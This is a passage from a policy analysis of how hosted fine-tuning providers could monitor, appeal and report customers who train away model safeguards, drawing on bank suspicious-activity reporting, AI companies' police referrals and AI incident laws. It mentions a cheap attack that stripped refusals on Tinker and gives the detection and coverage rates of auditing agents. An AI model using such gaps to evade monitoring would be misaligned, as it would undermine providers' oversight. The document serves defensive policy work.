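A full explanation of a rejection could also help an attacker, but the provider could more safely say whether the file, the model or the grader caused it, and whether the check had changed since the customer's last job. A reviewer could discuss details such as the offending lines only with customers whose identity and purpose the provider has verified. If an auditing agent had flagged the job, the reviewer could confirm or correct its written reasons.

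Providers could also prevent some of these disputes by testing each new version of a check, before introducing it, on jobs that passed the old one. If many of those jobs failed, either the old version had missed many harmful jobs or, more probably, the new one was wrong. The provider could also measure false alarms on these jobs, since there would be thousands of them and most would be legitimate. It would have to keep customers' data long enough to run these tests, and tell customers that it does.

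Customers need a way to appeal a provider's mistaken decisions. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people who think the company has wrongly banned them can submit a form, and its Safeguards team can investigate. People banned from Anthropic's consumer plans for violating its usage policy can still log in to export their data. A fine-tuning provider could likewise return a banned customer's prompts and other files while keeping the trained weights.

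Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for bans across the company's services, not for fine-tuning in particular. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024, based on figures in *Platform Security* (2025). The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became better at correcting them.

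The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful bans, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. A fine-tuning provider could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans.

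## Reporting suspicion to the authorities

After a provider closes an account, the customer can still go to another provider or keep using a model they have already downloaded, and the provider has no power to search or question anyone. A US bank that suspects a customer of crime has to tell the government. AI companies also report some users to the police, but they follow rules they wrote themselves for threats of violence, and those rules fit suspicious training jobs badly.

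### How banks report

The US duty is set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report (SAR) if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide where it came from.
- The customer is trying to evade the rules on bank reporting.
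- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

A bank that has "reason to suspect" wrongdoing must report it, so it can't escape the duty by ignoring obvious signs. It may also have to report a payment without knowing what crime is behind it, though it must first look for an innocent explanation. Under a similar rule, a provider would have to report a hospital that trained a model to break into networks and couldn't explain why. The duty also covers attempted transactions, so a bank that turns the customer away must still report the attempt.

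According to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), banks don't have to report cash transactions just under the $10,000 threshold unless they have some reason to suspect that the customer is breaking the law.

The bank has 30 days to file its report from when it first detects the facts, or 60 if it can't yet identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone the police at once. On the form, the bank gives details of the suspects, the activity and itself, then writes a narrative explaining what looked wrong. The report can be short because the bank keeps the supporting documents for five years and hands them over if FinCEN or the police ask.

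Neither the bank nor its staff may tell the customer about the report. If someone subpoenas the report for a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. The bank may discuss the underlying facts, as long as nobody involved in the transaction learns that it has filed a report. The law protects the bank and its employees from lawsuits over what they report, even when they were not required to report it.

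Banks can share the underlying facts with one another to prepare a joint report. Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 also lets FinCEN send banks the names of suspects and ask them to search their records. Under the same section, banks that register with FinCEN can warn each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing without being sued for it.

British banks report to the National Crime Agency, and the duty has no minimum amount. For AI providers, the difference in timing matters more. A British bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the agency for consent before making the payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal normally gives investigators another 31 days to act. EU law similarly requires banks to hold a suspicious transaction until they have reported it, where possible. A US bank may lawfully file its report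 weeks after the money has gone. The British approach would suit fine-tuning better, since a report filed 30 days after a customer downloads a model is too late to stop the download.

### What AI companies do now

AI companies mostly respond to misuse by banning the user. OpenAI also publishes reports on some cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more convincing messages to their targets. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a group of accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel while hiding its Russian origins. These reports help other companies recognise the same operation, but they also show the people behind it what OpenAI knows.

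Companies can exchange warnings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It is unclear whether they also share the names of banned customers, which a fine-tuning provider would need in order to recognise them.

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for going to the police. Software flags a conversation or account, and trained staff read it in context. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, the company investigates further, and it notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A conversation can qualify even if the user doesn't mention a target, a method or a time.

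OpenAI had loosened its criteria in this way before it published the rule, and a shooting in Canada brought them under close scrutiny. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's reviewers banned the account but decided that it showed no credible and imminent planning, and OpenAI did not tell the police. Several employees had urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

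Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI. Two weeks after the shooting, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would report the same account if it found it today. O’Leary also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds OpenAI's software uses. The suspect had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the suspect's name.

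The case shows that a company can detect a user, read the conversations and ban the account while the authorities still know nothing. The second account also shows that a ban alone can achieve little. The case doesn't show that a report would have prevented the shooting.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many arrests or charges followed. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these figures.

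In one case OpenAI cites, it told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing plans to kill his son, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A report on a training job could also mislead investigators if it included the prompts but left out the grader, because some prompts, such as those for training a content filter, can look alarming on their own.

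*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police in about six weeks. In August, a user in San Francisco claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as a target. The company notified the police four days later. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police had not charged him by early September. The second user, a woman in Florida, allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that deputies arrested her at home. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa doesn't object to either referral, but complains that Anthropic has not published the threshold it applied or said who decides.

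Anthropic requires valid legal process before it answers a government request for customers' data, except in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. OpenAI (2026) has a similar policy. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a broader clause, in effect since 8 July 2026, lets Anthropic share personal data with the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for instance to prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity. But Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026) reports that the policy doesn't apply to Enterprise, Team or API accounts. If a fine-tuning provider excluded the same accounts, the clause wouldn't cover most of its customers, and their contracts would determine what it could disclose.

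None of these rules was written for training jobs. A customer who trains away a model's refusals breaks OpenAI's ban on circumventing its safeguards and can expect to lose the account. But the training job would rarely identify a victim or a date, so a reviewer who applied the test of imminent and credible risk would probably ban the customer without reporting them, as OpenAI did in June 2025.

AI companies already report one kind of crime, child sexual abuse material, on a scale closer to that of banks. US law requires online services to report any such material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of these reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. By comparison, there were just over two police referrals a day for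 violence in the third quarter. There are fewer offenders than reports, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or file.

This system works at such volume partly because the material itself is illegal, so a reviewer can recognise an offence by looking at it. Making a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't illegal, and anyone can download one. A provider that reported a customer for making such a model would be guessing what the customer planned to do with it.

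### What AI laws require

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on reporting serious online threats, notes that US and Canadian law allow companies to give users' personal information to officials in an emergency but don't require it. Newer AI laws do require reports, but mostly about things that have gone wrong with a developer's own model. The table shows what these laws cover and includes the bank rule for comparison.

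| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rule | Suspicion about a customer's transaction | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | FinCEN |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Critical safety incidents with the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
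| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027) | Similar incidents | 72 hours | A state office for AI |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

SB 53 comes closest to covering a fine-tuning customer, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Merely training a model to help with cyberattacks would not meet any part of this definition.

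The California law also applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a threshold meant for frontier models. A company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model is not that model's developer, so the law would not cover much of what customers train on Tinker, even if a tuned model hurt someone.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. If a customer's tuned model contributed to a death, the developer of the original model might have to report it. By then, it would be too late for a report on the training job to be useful.

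Canada's proposed response to Tumbler Ridge also includes no duty to report users. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill, as introduced in June, would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill someone and put the user in touch with a human crisis worker. Companies would also have to publish safety plans with statistics on their enforcement. The bill was before a parliamentary committee in early December and could still change, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

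So none of these measures currently requires a provider to report suspicions about a fine-tuning customer. A provider that wanted to report its suspicions would have to decide for itself what to say and to whom.

### A sketch of a report on a training job

Nobody appears to have published a design for such a report, so the one below is an original sketch modelled on the bank's form.

| Part | Contents | Reason to include it |
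|---|---|---|
| Customer | Verified identity, owners, stated purpose, linked accounts | Lets the recipient connect reports from different providers |
| Job | Base model, dates, earlier jobs by the same customer | Shows harm spread over several jobs |
| Prompts | A summary and a few typical examples | Shows the subject without handing over the whole file |
| Grader or reward record | The grader's code or instructions; on Tinker, answers with the numbers the customer's script returned | Shows what the customer was rewarding |
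| Test results | Refusals and dangerous skills before and after training, and the false positive rate of each check | Separates measured changes from the provider's opinion |
| Innocent explanations | What the customer said when asked, and any proof of permission | Stops the recipient from mistaking a safety researcher for an attacker |
| Actions taken | Whether the provider held the model or closed the account, and whether the customer had already downloaded the weights | Tells the recipient how urgent the case is |

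The provider should leave the trained model and its most dangerous answers out of the report, since a file that passes through several offices could leak. The provider could keep them, along with the full prompts and grader, and hand them over on a lawful request, as banks do with supporting documents. Holding this material back would also reduce the harm to an honest customer reported by mistake.

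A spending threshold for reports would be useless, since the attack on Tinker cost only $20. It would be better for the provider to report a customer only when a repeatable test shows that the model has lost its safeguards or gained a dangerous skill, and the customer has been asked and has given no reasonable explanation. Requiring both would avoid reporting customers who were just careless or whose work merely sounds alarming.

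Asking for an explanation could alert a guilty customer. The provider could limit this risk by withholding the model first, then asking as a routine part of its safety review, without mentioning a possible report. If the customer had already downloaded the weights and the tests pointed to a serious danger, the provider might do better to report at once and leave the questions to investigators.

In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, reporting every job that the auditing agents flagged would produce about a hundred reports, nearly all of them wrong. Reporting only the jobs that a second, independent check also flagged would reduce that to about ten. A small office could investigate ten reports properly, but if it received a hundred, it would probably learn to ignore most of them.

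No existing office is an obvious recipient for reports of suspicion. FinCEN has experience handling confidential reports about customers, but its expertise is in finance. The FBI can investigate people and already receives referrals from OpenAI, though its agents would need help to judge whether a rise in a harmfulness score is meaningful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models but has no police powers. California's emergency office will receive reports of incidents, which are easier to recognise than grounds for suspicion.

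An office modeled on NCMEC, with technical staff, could receive the reports, repeat the tests, discard the weak cases and send the rest to the police. It could also notice when several providers had reported the same person, which none of them could see alone.

### Missing legal protections

The law protects a bank that reports a suspicion, even when there is no emergency. A provider that reported a training job today would not have that protection, and if the report were wrong, the customer might sue for breach of contract or damage to their reputation. US law makes exceptions for emergencies, but these are meant for danger of death or serious injury, and a provider would struggle to describe most training jobs that way.

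Providers also have no rule like the one that bars banks from tipping off customers about a report. Anthropic, for instance, generally promises to notify users when a government asks for their data. Providers can choose to keep a report secret, but a court could order them to disclose it in a lawsuit. Under a rule like the banks', a provider would have to conceal only the report, and could still tell a customer that a model had failed a safety test.

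Sharing warnings with competitors is risky too. Section 314 explicitly protects banks that do this, while AI companies risk breaking privacy law and, as Egan and Heim warned, antitrust law. A shared list of suspected customers could also do lasting damage to anyone listed by mistake. Any legal protection for sharing should therefore require companies to correct wrong entries and send the corrections to every company that received them.

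### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that the provider may be the only one able to notice the misuse. A victim of fraud can go to the police, but nobody outside the provider sees a customer training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. If the provider bans the customer without reporting it, the customer can start again at another provider with a clean record. Providers also have commercial reasons not to report, since reports could scare away customers and draw attention to weaknesses in their own safeguards. A legal duty would apply to all competing providers, so careful ones wouldn't lose business by reporting.

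The objections are serious. Training data can include medical records or private messages, and a grader can contain methods that a company spent years developing. Keeping most of this material with the provider would reduce the exposure but not eliminate it. Customers might also avoid hosted services and train on their own machines, where nobody monitors them. Those who left would probably include companies with valuable secrets and researchers who study dangerous behaviour, while an attacker who wanted one of the largest models might have little choice but to stay.

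A duty to report could also flood the receiving office with reports. If a provider faces a $100,000 fine for each required report it fails to file, and filing costs $100, it will save money on average by reporting any job with more than about a 0.1% chance of requiring a report. Protection from lawsuits makes this worse, because the provider then risks almost nothing by reporting innocent people. Fines for failing to report should therefore apply only to clear neglect, such as ignoring a confirmed test result.

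A reporting law would also have to specify how hard a provider must look for misuse. The US law on child abuse material requires companies to report what they find but doesn't make them search for it. If a law on training jobs worked the same way, a provider could avoid the duty by learning less, for example by leaving the grader on the customer's machine. Banks can't avoid their duty this way because other rules require them to know their customers and monitor transactions. An effective duty to report would therefore need some minimum duty to test, which would make it a much larger regulation than a reporting requirement alone.

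There is also no public evidence yet of how many such reports there would be, or of anyone causing harm with a model trained through hosted RFT, so a broad duty to report is hard to justify now. Legal protection for voluntary reports, together with an office able to assess them, would be easier to defend. Providers that already suspect a customer could then report without fear of a lawsuit, and their reports would show whether there is enough misuse to make reporting compulsory. However, a voluntary system would produce no reports from the providers least willing to look for misuse.

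## How well financial reporting works and what carries over

For decades, banks have had to report suspicious customers, so their record gives some idea of what a similar duty on AI providers might achieve. US financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators clearly use these reports, but it is much harder to tell whether the reports prevent enough crime to justify their cost.

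### How investigators use the reports

Government agencies searched FinCEN's database 63.9 million times that year. Most of the searches came from a few federal agencies that have connected the database to their own systems, and many were probably automatic.

Of the criminal investigations that the IRS, the US tax authority, opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a report from a financial firm, usually a SAR. But in 88.6% of them, a firm had filed at least one report about the main suspect. Reports therefore add to an existing case much more often than they start a new one.

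These links probably overstate how much the reports help. About two-thirds of the main suspects in the IRS cases had an automatic report on a large cash transaction, which may show only that they handled a lot of cash. FinCEN also counts 5,957 FBI arrests of people tied to reports, but it can't say how many of them the FBI would have arrested anyway.

Investigators say the reports are useful. In a survey of six federal agencies for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), 72% of staff said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 91% found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that too few people replied for the result to be reliable.

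In 2022 GAO found that most agencies didn't record whether a report had contributed to an arrest or conviction, so there was no complete record of which reports were useful, and FinCEN couldn't give banks much feedback. The Department of Justice has since published more statistics, but for most of the past three decades, banks have filed reports without learning what became of them.

Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that investigators followed up only about 10% of reports of suspicious activity, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. A report that isn't followed up at first can still help years later, when the same name appears in another case, and the IRS figures suggest that this happens often. In the meantime, though, the authorities hold private information about many people they never investigate.

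The clearest waste is in the automatic cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold, set in 1972, would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation.

Critics sometimes count these cash reports as if they were reports of suspicious activity. The title of *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasts two numbers that aren't comparable. About three-quarters of the 28.7 million are routine cash reports, and agents used reports in far more than 275 investigations.

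### Why seizure rates can't measure deterrence

The best-known criticism of the regime is that the authorities recover almost none of the money. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), the authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol warns that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive.

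In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) cite two other estimates of the share recovered, 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol. They call this performance abysmal but explain why it is weak evidence about deterrence.

Suppose criminals would make $M$ a year if there were no controls. The controls deter a share $d$ of that crime, and the authorities seize a share $s$ of the money from the rest. The seizure rate is then

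$$\frac{s(1-d)M}{(1-d)M}=s$$

The deterred share cancels out of the rate. If $M$ is $100 billion and the authorities seize 1% of whatever is not deterred, the rate is 1% whether the controls deter none of this crime or half of it. If they deter half, the amount seized falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion.

A provider's statistics would also leave out the attackers it deterred. If an identity check deters 40 of 50 would-be attackers and later checks catch five of the remaining ten, the provider's records would include the five it caught but not the 40 it deterred.

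Controls can also hurt criminals by making them use more expensive methods. *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the Moneyness blog, describes six Dutch cases in which drug traffickers paid specialists to smuggle cash to Colombia. Smuggling a typical load of €300,000 cost 10 to 15%, or €30,000 to €45,000. The post estimates that an ordinary bank transfer would cost about 0.5%, or €1,500, and treats the difference as a tax on crime.

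The argument is sound, but six cases are weak evidence for it. The operations may not be typical, because police had caught all of them. A reader of the post pointed out that the underlying study calls its explanation of why the smugglers chose cash "highly speculative and incomplete". Much of this tax also goes to other criminals.

The cost of compliance is almost as uncertain as the benefit. Judge and Kashyap cite a LexisNexis survey that put worldwide spending at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. LexisNexis sells compliance software, so it has an interest in showing that costs are high and rising. Pol's claim that compliance costs over a hundred times as much as it recovers also relies on an estimate of this size.

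GAO has no such interest, and its figures for individual banks are lower. It studied what 11 banks spent to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on these duties. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1% at the three largest. These figures cover only direct costs, and the 11 banks aren't representative of all banks.

The figures in this argument measure different things, so a low one doesn't refute a high one.

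| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% to 1.1% | Criminal money that the authorities recover | Pol; Judge and Kashyap |
| 5.4% | Automatic US cash reports that agencies opened through FinCEN's portal | GAO |
| About 10% | EU suspicion reports that led to further investigation | Europol |
| 11.7% | IRS criminal investigations that began with a financial firm's report | FinCEN |
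| 72% | US federal investigators and prosecutors who used the reports | GAO |

Judge and Kashyap conclude that the regime is better than no rules but achieves far less than it could. That seems right. There is good evidence that the reports help investigators, much weaker evidence that they deter crime, and no reliable way yet to compare either benefit with the cost.

### Where reporting breaks down

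Banks that fear punishment for missing a crime may file reports to protect themselves, whether or not the customer's conduct is suspicious. This is known as defensive filing. In 2004 AmSouth, a bank in Alabama, paid $50 million over failures that included not reporting suspicions. The following year FinCEN's director, William Fox, warned that banks were filing more defensive reports.

It is hard to say how much of today's volume is defensive. Judge and Kashyap count just over 60,000 SARs in 1996 and 280,000 in 2002, a small fraction of the present number. They point out that the growth could also come from more fraud or better detection. (Their figure for 2022, 3.6 million, is lower than FinCEN's 4.3 million, so the two series don't quite match.)

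Other banks monitor too few of their transactions. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges that included conspiracy to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to prosecutors, it had left 92% of its transaction volume outside its automatic monitoring for about six years. A fine-tuning provider could make the same mistake even with a much better check. The auditing agents that catch 56.2% of the harmful jobs they check would catch only about 4.5% of all harmful jobs if the provider ran them on 8% of its jobs, chosen without regard to risk. A provider that publishes a detection rate should therefore also publish the share of jobs it checks.

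Reports can also arrive too late. In November 2025 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined JPMorgan's European bank €45 million because in 2021 and 2022 it had systematically filed suspicious activity reports late. Money can cross several borders during such a delay, and a fine-tuning customer can download a model in minutes.

A bank can avoid judging risky customers individually by refusing all of them. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, the largest one serving Somalia. A London court delayed the closure of Dahabshiil's account, but Barclays' decision threatened the transfers from relatives abroad that many Somali families depended on. Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between effective controls, civil liberties and access to financial services. The equivalent for a fine-tuning provider would be to turn away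 every small security firm or every researcher who studies model refusals. This policy is tempting because the provider would lose little revenue.

AI has made it cheaper to file too many reports. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity* says that AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, has urged several banks to be more careful about using language models to write reports. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, did not want a flood of "low-quality" reports and warned that banks might file in bulk to avoid penalties. AI companies would find this even easier, because an auditing agent that has already investigated a job could write the whole report for a few cents. The office receiving the reports should therefore insist that a named person has read each one and repeated the main test.

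AUSTRAC has the opposite problem with wealth managers, which file too few reports. It found that 98% of them filed no suspicion reports in 2025, while three businesses filed nearly two-thirds of the industry's total. A legal duty evidently doesn't produce reports from firms that never look for suspicious activity, so if a fine-tuning provider filed no reports, that wouldn't be evidence that its customers were harmless.

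### Recent reforms in the United States

US policy has moved towards fewer duties and reports. In 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies from disclosing their owners, and it has since postponed investment advisers' reporting duties until January 2028, according to its 2026 proposal to change the rules for anti-money-laundering programmes. In March 2026 a House committee sent a bill to modernise the reporting thresholds to the full House.

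FinCEN estimated that doubling both reporting thresholds would have cut the number of cash reports in 2018 by 65%, but the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) by only 21%. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they would lose useful information if the thresholds were raised. That objection is weaker for cash reports, since agencies open so few of them.

The ownership exemption is harder to defend. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO: Expanded exemptions leave holes in beneficial ownership reporting* (2026) reported that GAO concluded in June 2026 that the Treasury had not dealt with the resulting gaps. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Director Cites ‘Urgent Need to Modernize’ AML Amid New Threats* reported that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, conceded that domestic shell companies still posed some risk. An AI provider that wants to know who controls a customer can therefore expect little help from a federal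 register.

FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. This is the agency's estimate of its own policy's benefits, and it doesn't show whether the policy also helped criminals.

### How far providers resemble banks

Money comes in standard units, so banks can add payments together and regulators can set one threshold for every bank. Harmful training has no such unit, because the price of a job is a poor guide to the damage and harmfulness scores depend on the judge model. Providers would have to agree on the same test questions, judge and pass mark before they could usefully compare reports.

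Banks also share a legal definition of the crime they are looking for, money laundering, which prosecutors can charge. A provider that finds a model no longer refuses harmful requests has usually found only a breach of its terms. But banks began reporting before that definition existed. Congress required cash reports in 1970 and made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, and FinCEN didn't exist to analyse the reports until 1990. Fine-tuning providers could likewise start keeping records before lawmakers agree on an offence. The early bank reports were still meant to help enforce existing tax and criminal laws, so providers could begin with jobs that point to a recognised crime, such as breaking into computers.

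Banks can report suspicious activity to FinCEN, but AI providers have no equivalent office. The banking record suggests that such an office should also tell each firm what happened to its reports. FinCEN could hardly do this for 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year, but an office that received a few dozen reports on training jobs could do it for all of them.

Providers need that feedback more than banks do, because they have few confirmed cases to learn from. In 2025, the FBI alone counted 2,795 convictions of people tied to financial reports. No comparable record exists for customers of hosted reinforcement fine-tuning. A provider can train harmful models itself to test its checks, but real attackers may behave differently from its staff.

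A provider has one large advantage over a bank, which is that it holds the trained model and can test it for the problem it suspects. If the result is unclear, it can repeat the test. A bank has no similar way to find out whether a payment will fund a crime. An outside expert could also test the model, which would make a provider's suspicion easier to check than a bank's.

If the customer hasn't downloaded the model, the provider can also withdraw every copy, although it can't undo what the customer has already done with the model's answers. Banks have much less success at recovering money. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims of online fraud reported losses of $362.6 million to FinCEN's rapid response programme. FinCEN's partners froze half of that money, and victims got back $95.5 million, or about 26%.

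FinCEN's power to ask financial firms whether they have dealt with a particular suspect might carry over especially well to fine-tuning. In fiscal year 2025 it asked about 6,883 people and companies on behalf of investigators and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each. Far fewer companies host fine-tuning, so a similar request could cover most of the market quickly. It would also avoid many false alarms, because it starts with evidence about a suspect instead of an odd-looking training job. But providers would have to keep records of who trained what, and the law would have to limit who could ask and why.

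### Customers who go elsewhere

Strict rules for one type of firm push some criminals to use another. Judge and Kashyap describe how scrutiny of US banks encouraged criminals to move money through other businesses, such as money transfer firms. Congress tightened the rules for these firms in 1994, but the IRS's supervision of them still seems weak. More recently, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, found that stablecoins had become the cryptocurrency most used in illicit transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Australia Warns That AI Could Accelerate Financial Crime*. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose value follows that of an ordinary currency. The finding doesn't prove that bank controls pushed criminals to stablecoins, since honest users like them too.

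A fine-tuning provider achieves less by refusing a customer who has good alternatives, such as another host or an open-weight model. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) makes a related point about crime, using a mathematical model that accounts for how useful dirty money is without laundering. A provider's controls do little to stop an attacker who can manage with a free model, just as a bank's controls do little to stop a thief who can spend stolen cash directly.

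Let $H$ be the harm a customer would do with the hosted model, $q$ the chance that a refused customer carries on with another model, and $H'$ the harm they would then do. On average, refusing the customer prevents

$$H-qH'$$

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this can vary.

| Hosted model | Chance of carrying on elsewhere | Harm with the alternative, relative to the hosted model | Share of harm prevented |
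|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Very large open-weight model | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Closed model stronger than any open one | 90% | 40% | 64% |

With a small open-weight model, a refusal mainly stops people who aren't trying very hard. Monitoring can still help honest customers who weaken a model by accident.

A very large open-weight model is harder to retrain elsewhere. Inkling, Thinking Machines' largest model, has 975 billion parameters, which take up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each. Loading them takes 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compression can reduce this several-fold, but training needs additional memory. An attacker can rent the processors, so the main obstacle may be the skill needed to run them. That skill will matter less as free software improves and AI agents take over more of the engineering.

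When Thinking Machines decided whether to release Inkling's weights, it considered whether the model's accessibility or suitability for customisation could make harmful abilities easier to use, even if other open models were just as capable. The same reasoning applies to Tinker, because a hosted service can add risk by making harmful training convenient. Monitoring can remove some of that risk even though the weights are already public.

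Monitoring probably matters most for closed models that are stronger than any open one. Thinking Machines' case for hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights is strongest for these models, because a customer who loses access has to use a weaker one. If the weights are public, the customer can download them instead.

Fine-tuning through a provider also leaves records that training a model at home does not, and these can help investigators even if no check raised an alarm at the time. The IRS figures suggest that bank reports are most useful in this way, as evidence in cases that investigators have already opened.

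Refusing a suspicious customer can prevent harm, but it can also destroy evidence. US police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can follow the money. A provider might similarly let a customer keep using an ordinary model under close watch while it withholds the tuned one. It should do this only at investigators' request and for a limited time, since it would be secretly watching a customer who might be innocent.

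Some defences still work when a customer leaves the provider's service and trains a model elsewhere. Thinking Machines is interested in filtering the documents used in a model's initial training to keep out dangerous specialist knowledge. In early studies it cites, such filtering lowered scores on tests of harmful knowledge and left unrelated abilities intact. An attacker who removed that model's refusals would gain less, whether they used Tinker or their own computers. The company calls this an open question, because a capable model might infer the missing knowledge, and the approach seems better suited to biology, which depends on specific laboratory findings, than to finding flaws in software.

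Monitoring protects a closed model only until an open model catches up or the company releases the weights. For Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines planned about a week between opening the model for tuning and releasing its weights. A week is enough to notice some kinds of misuse and perhaps postpone the release, but it gives people who defend computer systems very little time to prepare.
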